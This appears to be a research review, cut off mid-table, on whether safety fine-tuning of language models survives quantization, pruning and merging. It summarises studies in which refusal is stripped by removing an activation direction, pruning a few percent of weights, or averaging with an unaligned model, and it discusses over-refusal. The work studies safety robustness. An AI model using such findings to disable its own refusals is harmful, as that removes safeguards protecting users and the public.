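# Whether Safety Fine-Tuning Survives Quantization, Pruning and Merging

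## What safety fine-tuning and compression each do to a model's weights

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to decline harmful requests. Compression then shrinks the finished model to fit on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card. Both change the same numbers, the model's weights, so compression might undo some of the safety training. People often run a different copy from the one developers tested. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that third parties make many of the compressed copies, and that people usually check only whether a copy is still capable and assume it still refuses harmful requests.

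### The training stages that teach refusal

Weights are the values a neural network learns in training, and they determine its output. A large model has billions of them, arranged in tables called matrices. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes a reply by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, distinguishes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a huge collection of text, from post-training, which adapts it to instructions and human preferences. Pre-training produces a base model, and post-training that includes safety data turns it into an aligned model, the kind people chat with.

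Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example replies. To teach refusal, developers mix harmful prompts paired with refusals and ordinary prompts paired with answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises:

loss = α × (loss on refusals to harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to benign prompts)

Each loss is large when the model gives the target reply a low probability. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and raising it favours safety but may make the model less useful.

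*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and a frozen reference copy of the model limits how much it can change. In a safety pair, the preferred reply is a refusal. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the model generated when given a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to refuse. The developers chose the model's refusals.

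In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The scorer may be a second model trained to predict human rankings, or an automatic check. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety training run that sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt and dropped every prompt whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, because the model learns nothing from a prompt when every reply gets the same score.

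Few developers publish how much of their fine-tuning data concerns safety. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures for the Allen Institute for AI's models of the same name. For the Instruct version, safety datasets supplied about 110,000 of 2.15 million SFT prompts (5%) and about 27,000 of 260,000 DPO prompts (10%). The reinforcement learning stage used mathematics, code and general chat, with no safety category.

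Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints from each stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. A first round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which taught the model to reason at length, reduced this to 8.9%, and the Instruct SFT that followed reduced it to 3.0%. DPO then raised the rate slightly, and the final model's rate was 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate rose from 4.8% after Instruct SFT to 9.8% in the final Instruct model. In this pipeline, then, refusal came from SFT, and the later stages weakened it slightly. Other developers put more safety data into the later stages, so the contribution of each stage may differ in their models.

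### The update, and three ways it can be slight

Subtract a model's weights before a training stage from its weights after it, entry by entry, and the result is the stage's update:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, calls this update a "delta". "Safety training barely changes the weights" can mean that the update is small, sparse, or low-rank, and an update can have any one of these properties without the other two.

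Size here means the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Relative displacement is the update's norm divided by the norm of the starting weights. Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value did not change. A matrix turns an input into an output, and the update's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change that output. If every row of the update is a multiple of one row, the update can move the output only along a single line, whatever the input. Stable rank is a continuous version of rank, equal to the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. The largest singular value is the most the matrix can stretch an input of length one.

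Take a starting matrix with rows (5, −5) and (5, 5), whose norm is 10, and apply three different updates to it.

| Update, row by row | Unchanged weights | Stable rank (at most 2) | Relative displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), (0, 3): sparse | 2 of 4 | 2 | 0.42 |
| (3, 3), (3, 3): low-rank | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| (0.01, −0.01), (0.01, 0.01): small | 0 of 4 | 2 | 0.002 |

How sparse a fine-tuning update appears depends on how the computer stores the weights. The usual 16-bit format has gaps between the values it can represent, and a change much smaller than the gap leaves the stored value unchanged. Shiromani shows that an update can therefore look sparse on disk even though training computed a change for every weight.

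### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent sixteen values, so a 4-bit copy replaces each weight with one of sixteen values. A single set of sixteen would be too coarse for a whole matrix, so most methods divide the matrix into small groups of weights and give each group its own set.

Here is one group of eight weights, ranging from −0.70 to 0.80, rounded by hand. Sixteen evenly spaced points across that range have fifteen gaps between them, so the quantization step, the distance between neighbouring points, is 1.50 / 15 = 0.10. Quantization rounds each weight to its nearest point. For each weight, the file stores only the point's number, which the computer turns back into a weight when it runs the model.

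| Original | −0.70 | −0.32 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Restored | −0.70 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Rounding error | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0 |

The rounding error is the restored weight minus the original, and here it never exceeds half a step. The largest and smallest weights in a group set the step, so one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. Smaller groups reduce the problem but take more space, because each group needs its own stored step and starting point. Kaya's standard 4-bit copies, with groups of 64, took 4.5 bits per weight, and groups of 32 took 5.

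The procedure above is round-to-nearest, which uses only the weights. GPTQ rounds a matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to offset the error. It uses a sample of text (calibration data) to estimate which errors matter most. AWQ also uses calibration data, to find the weights that multiply large inputs, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. The k-quants in GGUF files, the format used by llama.cpp, divide larger blocks of weights into small groups and compress the groups' scales. Mixes such as Q4_K_M also use extra bits for some matrices. NF4 spaces its sixteen points closer together near zero, where most weights lie. MXFP4 stores each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number, with one power-of-two scale for every 32 weights.

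Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore have quite different rounding errors. Here, "build" means one such copy, made with a given method and settings.

### Pruning and merging

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the weights already closest to zero. The Wanda score also accounts for the input each weight multiplies, since a weight's effect depends on both. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the score as the weight's absolute value times the norm of its input over a calibration set. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has norm 0.1, while another weight in the same row is 0.1 and its input has norm 2. Magnitude pruning removes the second weight, but Wanda removes the first, because their scores are 0.05 and 0.2. Because the score depends on the calibration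 text, a calibration set without harmful prompts gives no direct information about which weights matter for refusing them.

Both pruning scores are calculated from a weight's full value, not from the change safety fine-tuning made to it. Almost all of that value may come from pre-training. Setting a weight to zero removes both the pre-trained value and whatever safety fine-tuning added to it.

Merging combines models of the same shape by averaging their weights. It is a routine step in development. For example, Ettinger and colleagues made one of their Olmo 3 checkpoints as a weighted average of two they had trained with different learning rates. If two models descend from the same base, their equal average is the base plus half of each model's update. Averaging a safety-tuned model equally with a sibling that never had safety training therefore halves the safety update in every weight.

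### How researchers measure refusal

The usual test gives the model a fixed list of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share it declines, and the attack success rate is the share it answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses "attack success rate" only for tests in which somebody is trying to get around the refusal, and "harmfulness rate" for plain requests. Wei and colleagues use "attack success rate" for both.

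A simple way to detect refusals is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method counts a garbled reply as a successful attack because it contains none of those phrases, which is a serious defect when compression has made the model less fluent. Most recent work instead uses a judge, another language model that labels the reply. *WildGuard* (2024) introduces a judge that labels harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals separately. Judges also make mistakes. Kaya labelled several hundred replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 78% to 90% of them, depending on the model, so a difference of a few points between two builds is meaningful only if the experiment is carefully designed.

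Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model declines a harmless request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measure it as the share of benign prompts refused, and they also compute the share of harmful prompts refused. Both figures are needed to tell whether a model has become better at recognising harm or just refuses more of everything.

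Perplexity, the standard check on a compressed model, measures how well the model predicts a reference text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Reference texts are ordinary prose that rarely contains refusals, so a compressed model can score well on perplexity even if compression has changed which requests it refuses.

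### The refusal direction and the first few tokens

While a model reads a prompt, each layer uses its fixed weights to compute a long list of numbers, called activations, that vary with the prompt. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average activations for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones, and called the result the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply when the researchers removed the component along this direction from the activations. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous.

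Joad and colleagues later found that eleven kinds of refusal each have their own direction, and that most of these directions are only moderately similar. Pushing the activations along any one of them still raised refusal and over-refusal in much the same way. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two other replies to the single-direction account. One finds families of directions that can control refusal, and the other separates the model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. A single direction is probably too simple a description of the mechanism, but it works well as a measure of refusal.

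Refusal also happens early in a reply. Qi and colleagues compared the token predictions of aligned models and their base models on harmful replies, and found that they differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. When they started the Llama-2-7B base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful replies dropped from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. Aligned models whose replies already began with harmful text continued it more than half the time. This pattern is called shallow alignment. It seems to result from the usual training recipe rather than being inevitable, since *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of the reply.

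### The erasure hypothesis and its rival

If the weight of 0.04 in the rounded group was 0.03 before safety training, both values round to 0.00, so the build stores the same value for that weight as it would have without the training. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) states that whether a weight changes after rounding depends on the size of its update relative to the local step, and that the step depends on the size of the original weights, not on how much a given weight matters to the behaviour.

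The erasure hypothesis generalises this to the claim that compression removes safety training because the weight changes involved are too small, or too few, to survive. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) credits earlier work with discovering that quantization can "silently erase safety guardrails" while perplexity stays low. To explain lost refusals, though, the hypothesis has to apply to the update that produced the refusals. In Olmo 3 they came from SFT, which moves the weights much further than DPO does, so the loss of a tiny DPO update would not by itself explain lost refusals there.

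The rival view is that the safety update survives compression, but compression disturbs refusal anyway, as any change to the weights might. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantization with random noise and hardware faults as generic perturbations that may be enough to degrade safety behaviour. Shallow alignment and the refusal direction make this plausible. If whether a model refuses depends on the first few tokens of its reply, and those tokens depend heavily on one direction in the activations, a small disturbance could change the outcome in borderline cases.

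If rounding erases the safety update, the quantized model should move back towards the model as it was before safety training, and refusals should fall. If the rounding error is unrelated to the update, there is no reason to expect it to favour compliance, so refusals might fall in one model and rise in another. Kaya divides this second possibility further, asking whether any disturbance of the same size would move a given model the same way, or whether the result depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors in one quantized version.

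## How far post-training moves the weights, and how many it moves

The erasure hypothesis assumes that safety training changes the weights only slightly. Several developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage, so researchers can measure the change by subtracting one checkpoint from the next. In the open models described here, SFT moved the weights by about 15% of their norm, while preference training and reinforcement learning moved them by about 0.1%.

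### Distance moved at each stage

Shiromani measured 16 updates in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and earlier Tülu 3, and Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B that Hugging Face trained with DPO. The last column gives leverage, which is an update's effect on the model's output divided by the effect of a random weight change of the same size.

| Stage | Updates | Relative displacement | Stored weights unchanged | Leverage |
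|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late pre-training | 2 | 0.37–0.38 | 0% | 0.78–0.95 |
| SFT | 2 | 0.15–0.16 | 1% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning straight from the base model | 5 | 0.0006–0.0015 | 53–72% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | 4 | 0.0004–0.0014 | 26–79% | 378–22,570 |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO | 3 | 0.0007–0.0011 | 61–79% | 410–665 |

The pre-training row covers two late stretches of Olmo 3's pre-training, both ending at the finished base model. In Olmo 3's Instruct version, the SFT checkpoint lies 0.162 from the base model, and DPO then moved the weights by 0.00088, about 1/180 of that distance.

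In these models, safety updates are therefore tiny if they come from DPO or reinforcement learning, but not if they come from SFT. Refusal data can be included at any of these stages. Latif and colleagues' tests showed that Olmo 3 learned to refuse during SFT, which was by far the largest update in its post-training.

A displacement of 0.15 comes from a large SFT stage with millions of examples, and smaller stages move the weights much less. Shiromani also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 600 steps of eight examples each. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold increased SFT's final displacement from 0.0013 to 0.037, and DPO's from 0.0003 to 0.030. In these runs, the learning rate affected displacement more than the training method did. A developer who adds refusals with a short round of SFT at a low learning rate could move the weights as little as a typical DPO update does.

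All these figures describe whole training stages, and safety data was only part of each stage or absent from it. Olmo 3's 0.162, for example, also includes changes from training on mathematics, code and ordinary conversation. The reinforcement learning rows come mainly from runs on mathematics, code and instruction following. Subtracting checkpoints cannot separate these contributions, because every example acts on the same weights. A developer could isolate the safety part by training a stage twice, with and without the safety data, and comparing the results. None of these measurements do that, and refusal training alone may change the weights much less than the whole stage does.

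### How much a small update can do

Leverage relies on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Start from a checkpoint and add a fraction α of an update Δ to its weights. At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For small α, the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities is approximately

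KL ≈ (α² / 2) × Var(JΔ)

Here JΔ is the list of changes in the scores per unit of α, and the variance weights each token by its current probability. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the probabilities alone, so only the unevenness of the changes matters, and the variance measures that. Shiromani averages over all positions in a text and divides by the squared relative displacement, which gives the effect per unit of movement:

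c(Δ) = ½ × average of Var(JΔ) / (relative displacement)²

Leverage compares this with the average for random changes made at the same checkpoint:

leverage = c(Δ) / c(random)

An update with a leverage of 1 changes the model's predictions no more than random noise of the same size. Leverage is about 1 for the two stretches of pre-training, about 5 for SFT, and 22,570 for the most extreme DPO update, Tülu 3's. The KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a random change would have to be about 150 times larger than Tülu 3's DPO update to have the same effect. A change that large would be about 13% of the norm of the weights, if this quadratic approximation still held at that distance.

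The size of an update alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect, though the distance SFT moved the weights still matters a lot. Olmo 3's Instruct SFT has about a thousandth of the leverage of the DPO stage that followed, but it moved the weights 180 times as far, and the effect grows with the square of the distance. On these figures, SFT changed the model's predictions about 30 times as much as DPO did. This estimate assumes that the base model and the SFT checkpoint are equally sensitive to random changes, and the approximation is rough for an update as large as SFT's.

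Most of an update's effect on the output comes from how its changes to different weights work together. When Shiromani randomized the signs of the changes in Olmo 3's Instruct DPO update but kept their sizes and positions, the effect on the output fell by a factor of 1,625. The same comparison predicts how well an update tolerates random deletion of its entries, which matters for merging.

The gap between SFT and DPO in the table partly reflects how far each stage had moved the weights. In one SFT run on the half-billion-parameter model, leverage fell from 267 to 35 as displacement rose from 0.00024 to 0.0013. When Shiromani compared the two methods at the same displacement of about 0.001, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT. The DPO recipe also affects leverage. On OLMo 2, an earlier one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, the developers' own recipe gave about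 five to six times the leverage of a plain one at equal displacement, mainly because it combined a loss that averages over the length of each reply with a larger batch of examples per step.

These figures were measured on web pages, conversations, mathematics and code, and an update's effect on refusals of harmful requests could be larger or smaller than its effect on that mixture. But independent evidence suggests that distance in weight space predicts behaviour poorly. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied how much of their earlier skill models lose when they learn a new task. In a small image-classification test, the KL divergence between the new and original models on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change accounted for between 34% and 58%. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones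 did.

### Sparse updates of nearly full rank

The best-known claim about how many weights change comes from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared published checkpoints and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by 0.00001 or less. After reinforcement learning or preference training, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, the figure was 86%. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. The changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed.

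They then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with reinforcement learning, and froze every weight that had stayed the same the first time. The restricted runs matched or beat the originals on every test the researchers chose. In the DPO run, 94% of the final weights matched the original run's to within the tolerance, as did 90.5% in the reinforcement learning run. This appears to support the sparse account strongly, since the weights that seemed not to change could apparently stay frozen without hurting the results.

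Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix leaves 99.98% of the entries unchanged, but the update has the maximum rank of 4,096 because each changed entry links a different input to a different output.

A full-rank update does not show that the model needed every direction to learn what it learned. Rank counts a direction however small the change along it, so scattered small rounding differences are enough to give a matrix nearly full rank, though its stable rank could still be low. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that reinforcement learning restricted to updates of very low rank, even rank one, can match unrestricted training. How many directions refusal needs is a separate question,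 which researchers have studied by altering directions in the model.

### How 16-bit storage hides small changes

Most developers store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 0.03125 and 0.0625, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.000244 apart. If a weight is exactly 0.03125, rounding to the nearest value discards any increase smaller than half that gap, 0.000122, which is 1/256 of the weight. For a weight just under 0.0625, the same threshold is about 1/512 of the weight. Above 0.0625 the gaps are wider, so it takes a larger change to alter the stored value.

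Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. At a rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, it takes 41 steps in the same direction to raise our weight of 0.03125 by 0.000122. Standard training programs add each step to a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights. The bf16 value then stays at 0.03125 for 40 steps and changes to 0.031494 on the 41st. Without a master copy, every step starts from 0.03125 and rounds back to it, so the weight never moves.

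Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, observed this absorption during reinforcement learning on five models of up to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99% of them had non-zero gradients. The master copy kept accumulating changes that did not yet show in the bf16 copy.

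Without a master copy, the same rounding makes any kind of training look sparse. Shiromani ran SFT and DPO on the half-billion-parameter model with and without master weights, using the same data. The runs without master weights left 99% of the weights unchanged at the lowest learning rate, about 90% at the middle rate and 36% to 46% at the highest. In the runs with master weights, essentially every weight changed. At the two lower rates, the weights also moved 1.5 to 14 times further with a master copy, so the missing changes were a real loss of training, not just an effect of how the weights were saved. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with the share of changed weights rising roughly in proportion to the learning rate until it levels off.

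### Whether the sparsity is real

The original share of unchanged weights was high partly because the count ignored changes smaller than 0.00001. Neighbouring bf16 values are closer together than that for weights smaller than about 0.002, so a weight could move to a new stored value and still count as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues give near-exact counts in an appendix. Their highest figure falls from 96% to 72%, and the figure for one reinforcement learning model falls from 81% to 52%. The figure for Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter DPO model falls less, from 81% to 76%, and Shiromani also obtained 76% for that model.

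Zhu and colleagues counted the unchanged weights again, using a tolerance that scales with each weight, so that a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored bits are the same. On a newer set of models, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6% and 19%. Reinforcement learning therefore does leave more of the weights in the stored files unchanged than SFT does, although the percentages are often lower than the first study suggested.

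When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically, but their weight updates were not sparse at all. To test the effect of rounding in another way, Zhu and colleagues kept bf16 and raised the learning rate so that more changes would clear the rounding threshold. Most of the sparsity disappeared.

In the closest check on a released model, Shiromani re-ran OLMo 2's DPO stage from the published SFT checkpoint, using the published recipe and 32-bit master weights. Two runs with the data in different orders ended within 1% of the released model's displacement and within 4% of its leverage. After rounding to bf16, 47.8% of the weights in one run and 47.9% in the other were identical to those in the SFT checkpoint, compared with 47.9% in the released model. Rounding the weights after training was therefore enough to reproduce the sparsity of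 the released model's update.

This re-run also bears on the erasure hypothesis, because rounding to bf16 is a mild form of compression. Rounding erased the change in nearly half of the weights but shifted the update's leverage by only 3%, so many weights can lose their change while the update's overall effect hardly moves. The lost changes were the smallest ones, and the weights that crossed a rounding threshold largely preserved the update's pattern.

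Deleting somewhat larger changes removed more of the update's effect. Shiromani took the released OLMo 2 update and set to zero every change smaller than two bf16 gaps, which raised the unchanged share from 48% to 75%. Leverage per unit of movement stayed about the same, but displacement fell from 0.00085 to 0.00060. This implies that the remaining quarter of the weights carried about 55% of the original effect on the model's predictions. Many small changes therefore add up, and a coarser format could destroy more of an update than bf16 does, though neither test measured refusals.

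### Why some weights change more than others

Rounding explains why small changes vanish, but not which weights receive larger ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that precision only amplifies an existing pattern. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer they examined closely, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 58%, compared with about 44% expected by chance. They then rearranged the internals of two layers in another model without altering its output. When they trained the rearranged model, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. The structure left by pre-training therefore seems to influence which weights later training changes.

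The visible changes were more common in weights close to zero and less common in weights that dominate a matrix's strongest directions. The bf16 threshold partly explains why they were more common near zero, since a small weight needs only a small change to reach its next stored value. Magnitude pruning removes these near-zero weights first.

The training data also affects how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparse updates mainly to training on text the model already finds likely. SFT on a mathematics model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, making the update as sparse as most from reinforcement learning. DPO on unfamiliar text left 7.7% unchanged in Zephyr. Shiromani counted 26% for Zephyr's DPO stage, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both counts are far below those for the other DPO models. If the pattern holds for safety data, SFT on refusals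 the model wrote itself, which Index SLM's developers chose, may change fewer stored weights than SFT on refusals people wrote.

The optimizer also affects how many weights move. Adam evens out step sizes, so weights with weak gradients move almost as far as weights with strong ones. Plain gradient descent doesn't make this correction. Mukherjee et al. (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, used it for reinforcement learning and got highly sparse updates without any other step to encourage sparsity.

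Useful learning can also be concentrated in a small share of the weights when training is free to change nearly all of them. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, ranked the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model before training by how strongly each one affects the model's output. They then ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and let only the top-ranked weights change. Training the top 0.1% recovered 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% recovered 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse, though Zhang and colleagues note that other small sets might also work. The experiment covered only mathematics, and refusal could be more or less concentrated.

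## How much of a model's weights refusal depends on

How far safety training moves the weights doesn't determine how many weights refusal depends on. Only a few of the changes in a large update might affect refusal, and even a tiny update might spread refusal over the whole network. To study how many weights matter, some researchers teach refusal with deliberately restricted updates, and others remove or transplant parts of models that already refuse.

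### Teaching refusal with one direction per matrix

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that limits the rank of the update in advance. It freezes each weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W:

W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, so the rank of the update cannot exceed r. The number α is a fixed scaling factor.

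Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught refusal to three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using harmful requests paired with refusals. When they trained every weight of the 14-billion-parameter model, the updates in most layers had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. They also trained a version of that model with rank-1 LoRA on only the MLPs, which process each token separately, and not on the attention parts, which move information between tokens. The LoRA version was about as safe as the fully trained one on two sets of harmful questions, and it kept more of its reasoning ability.

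The rank-1 update had one direction per matrix, so the 14-billion-parameter model, with 48 layers and three MLP matrices in each, had 144 separate directions. Training a single MLP matrix in each of the 16 middle layers worked nearly as well. That requires only about 300,000 trained numbers, but multiplying B by A changes every entry of each matrix, which amounts to about 1.1 billion weights, or 8% of the model.

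Whether a stable rank of 40 to 100 is high depends on the size of the matrix. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, gives the approximate stable rank of a random matrix with m rows and n columns:

stable rank of noise ≈ mn / (√m + √n)²

The 14-billion-parameter model has attention matrices of 5,120 × 5,120, and the formula gives a stable rank of 1,280 for noise of that shape. An update with a stable rank of 40 to 100 is 13 to 32 times more concentrated than that, though still far from a single direction, which would have a stable rank of 1.

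Altaf found that fine-tuning updates generally have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. After Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on general instructions, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's squared norm on average, compared with 0.6% for noise. Counting directions doesn't reveal this concentration, because about 97% of the update's directions were at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest, close to the 99.6% for noise. The nearly full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues reported are counts of this kind.

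This shape is not specific to safety training. Training on Wikipedia articles or Python code produced updates about as concentrated as training on instruction data did. DPO gave almost the same update when Altaf swapped half of the preference labels at random, which left no preference to learn. The rank of an update is therefore a poor guide to what the model learned.

The rank-1 result shows that a low-rank update is enough to teach refusal, but ordinary safety training may not produce one, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman's full fine-tuning did not. The extra directions in its update may be by-products of training every weight at once, or they may help with requests outside the test sets. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used only SFT and tested only plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal).

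They also analysed a simplified linear model, in which the loss after a rank-r update has a lower limit:

remaining loss ≥ C × (1 − r / s)

C is the average squared size of the outputs the model has to learn, and s is the stable rank of the mapping that produces them. If s were 50, a rank-1 update would leave at least 98% of C unlearned. In this simplified setting, a rank-1 update works only if the task is nearly one-dimensional, which would fit the evidence for a single refusal direction in the activations. But a language model has dozens of nonlinear layers, and many rank-1 changes can combine across them, so the bound is only suggestive.

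LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and ability when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried it on a small chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, had better results with chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they did test jailbreaks. They trained on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies, normally at rank 8 and without any general data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate on one jailbreak benchmark fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.5% to 53.5%. Training every weight on the same data reduced attack success to 0.05%, but the MMLU score fell to 9.3%, and models trained this way often refused harmless requests.

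These runs used only safety data, so they isolate the size of a safety update, which comparisons between released checkpoints cannot do. LoRA moved the weights further than full fine-tuning in most layers, even though its update spanned far fewer directions. DPO moved them much less than SFT did. A safety update can therefore be both low-rank and comparatively large, so even if refusal needs few directions, that is no evidence that its weight changes are too small to survive rounding.

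Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's mild side effects to its updates acting in directions nearly perpendicular to those the original weights amplify most. They compared the eight input directions that each original matrix amplifies most with the eight that its update amplifies most, scoring each pair from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). The highest scores were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA updates for finance and for code scored higher than the one for safety.

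Scores below 0.1 do not show that refusal has a separate place in the weights, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Among the thousands of pairs in this comparison, the highest score would be about 0.06 by chance. The safety update overlaps with the model's main directions roughly as little as a random low-rank update would.

### Small groups of weights with a large effect on refusal

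Wei and colleagues searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat for weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. Setting such weights to zero, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, about 2.5%, also raised it sharply.

The models' average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Three of the tests offer two answers and three offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%, and a model at 50% would have lost about two fifths of its margin over guessing. Wei and colleagues detected refusals by their stock phrases, so some replies counted as successes may have been garbled.

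In comparison runs, they removed the weights most important to refusal without sparing those that ordinary tasks needed, and accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing only 10% of the weights at random lowered accuracy below 50% and noticeably reduced safety. Removing the weights least relevant to refusal left accuracy largely stable and made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly more resistant to attacks. Pruning can therefore weaken refusal or slightly strengthen it, depending on which weights it removes.

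Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested the reverse, how much of a safety-trained model is enough to make another model safe. Their neurons are single activations inside an MLP, each with thousands of weights attached, whereas Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight. Chen and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B ordinary SFT, followed by DPO on harmlessness data. Throughout each reply by the SFT version, they overwrote the activations of 20,000 neurons with the DPO version's values. Overwriting these neurons, which were 2.9% to 5.7% of the total depending on the model, recovered over 90% of the DPO version's safety score. Overwriting the same number of random neurons had no effect.

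Chen and colleagues trained only scaling factors for activations in the MLP layers, not the weights, so the two versions could differ only in those layers. The result may not carry over to full fine-tuning, which might spread refusal more widely. Chen and colleagues also suggest that safety neurons already exist in base models and that safety training uses them. *SafeEvo* (2026) bases its training method on a similar idea, changing only the neurons of a refusal circuit already present in the base model.

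Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, transplanted weights instead of activations. Their largest test used RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained reasoning model, and the model its developers started from. They picked 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe refused and the starting model answered, and 100 harmless prompts, chosen similarly, to test over-refusal. Then they copied parts of RealSafe into the starting model and counted the refusals.

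| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Attention and MLP, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Attention and MLP, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP, best block of four layers | 13 | 1 |

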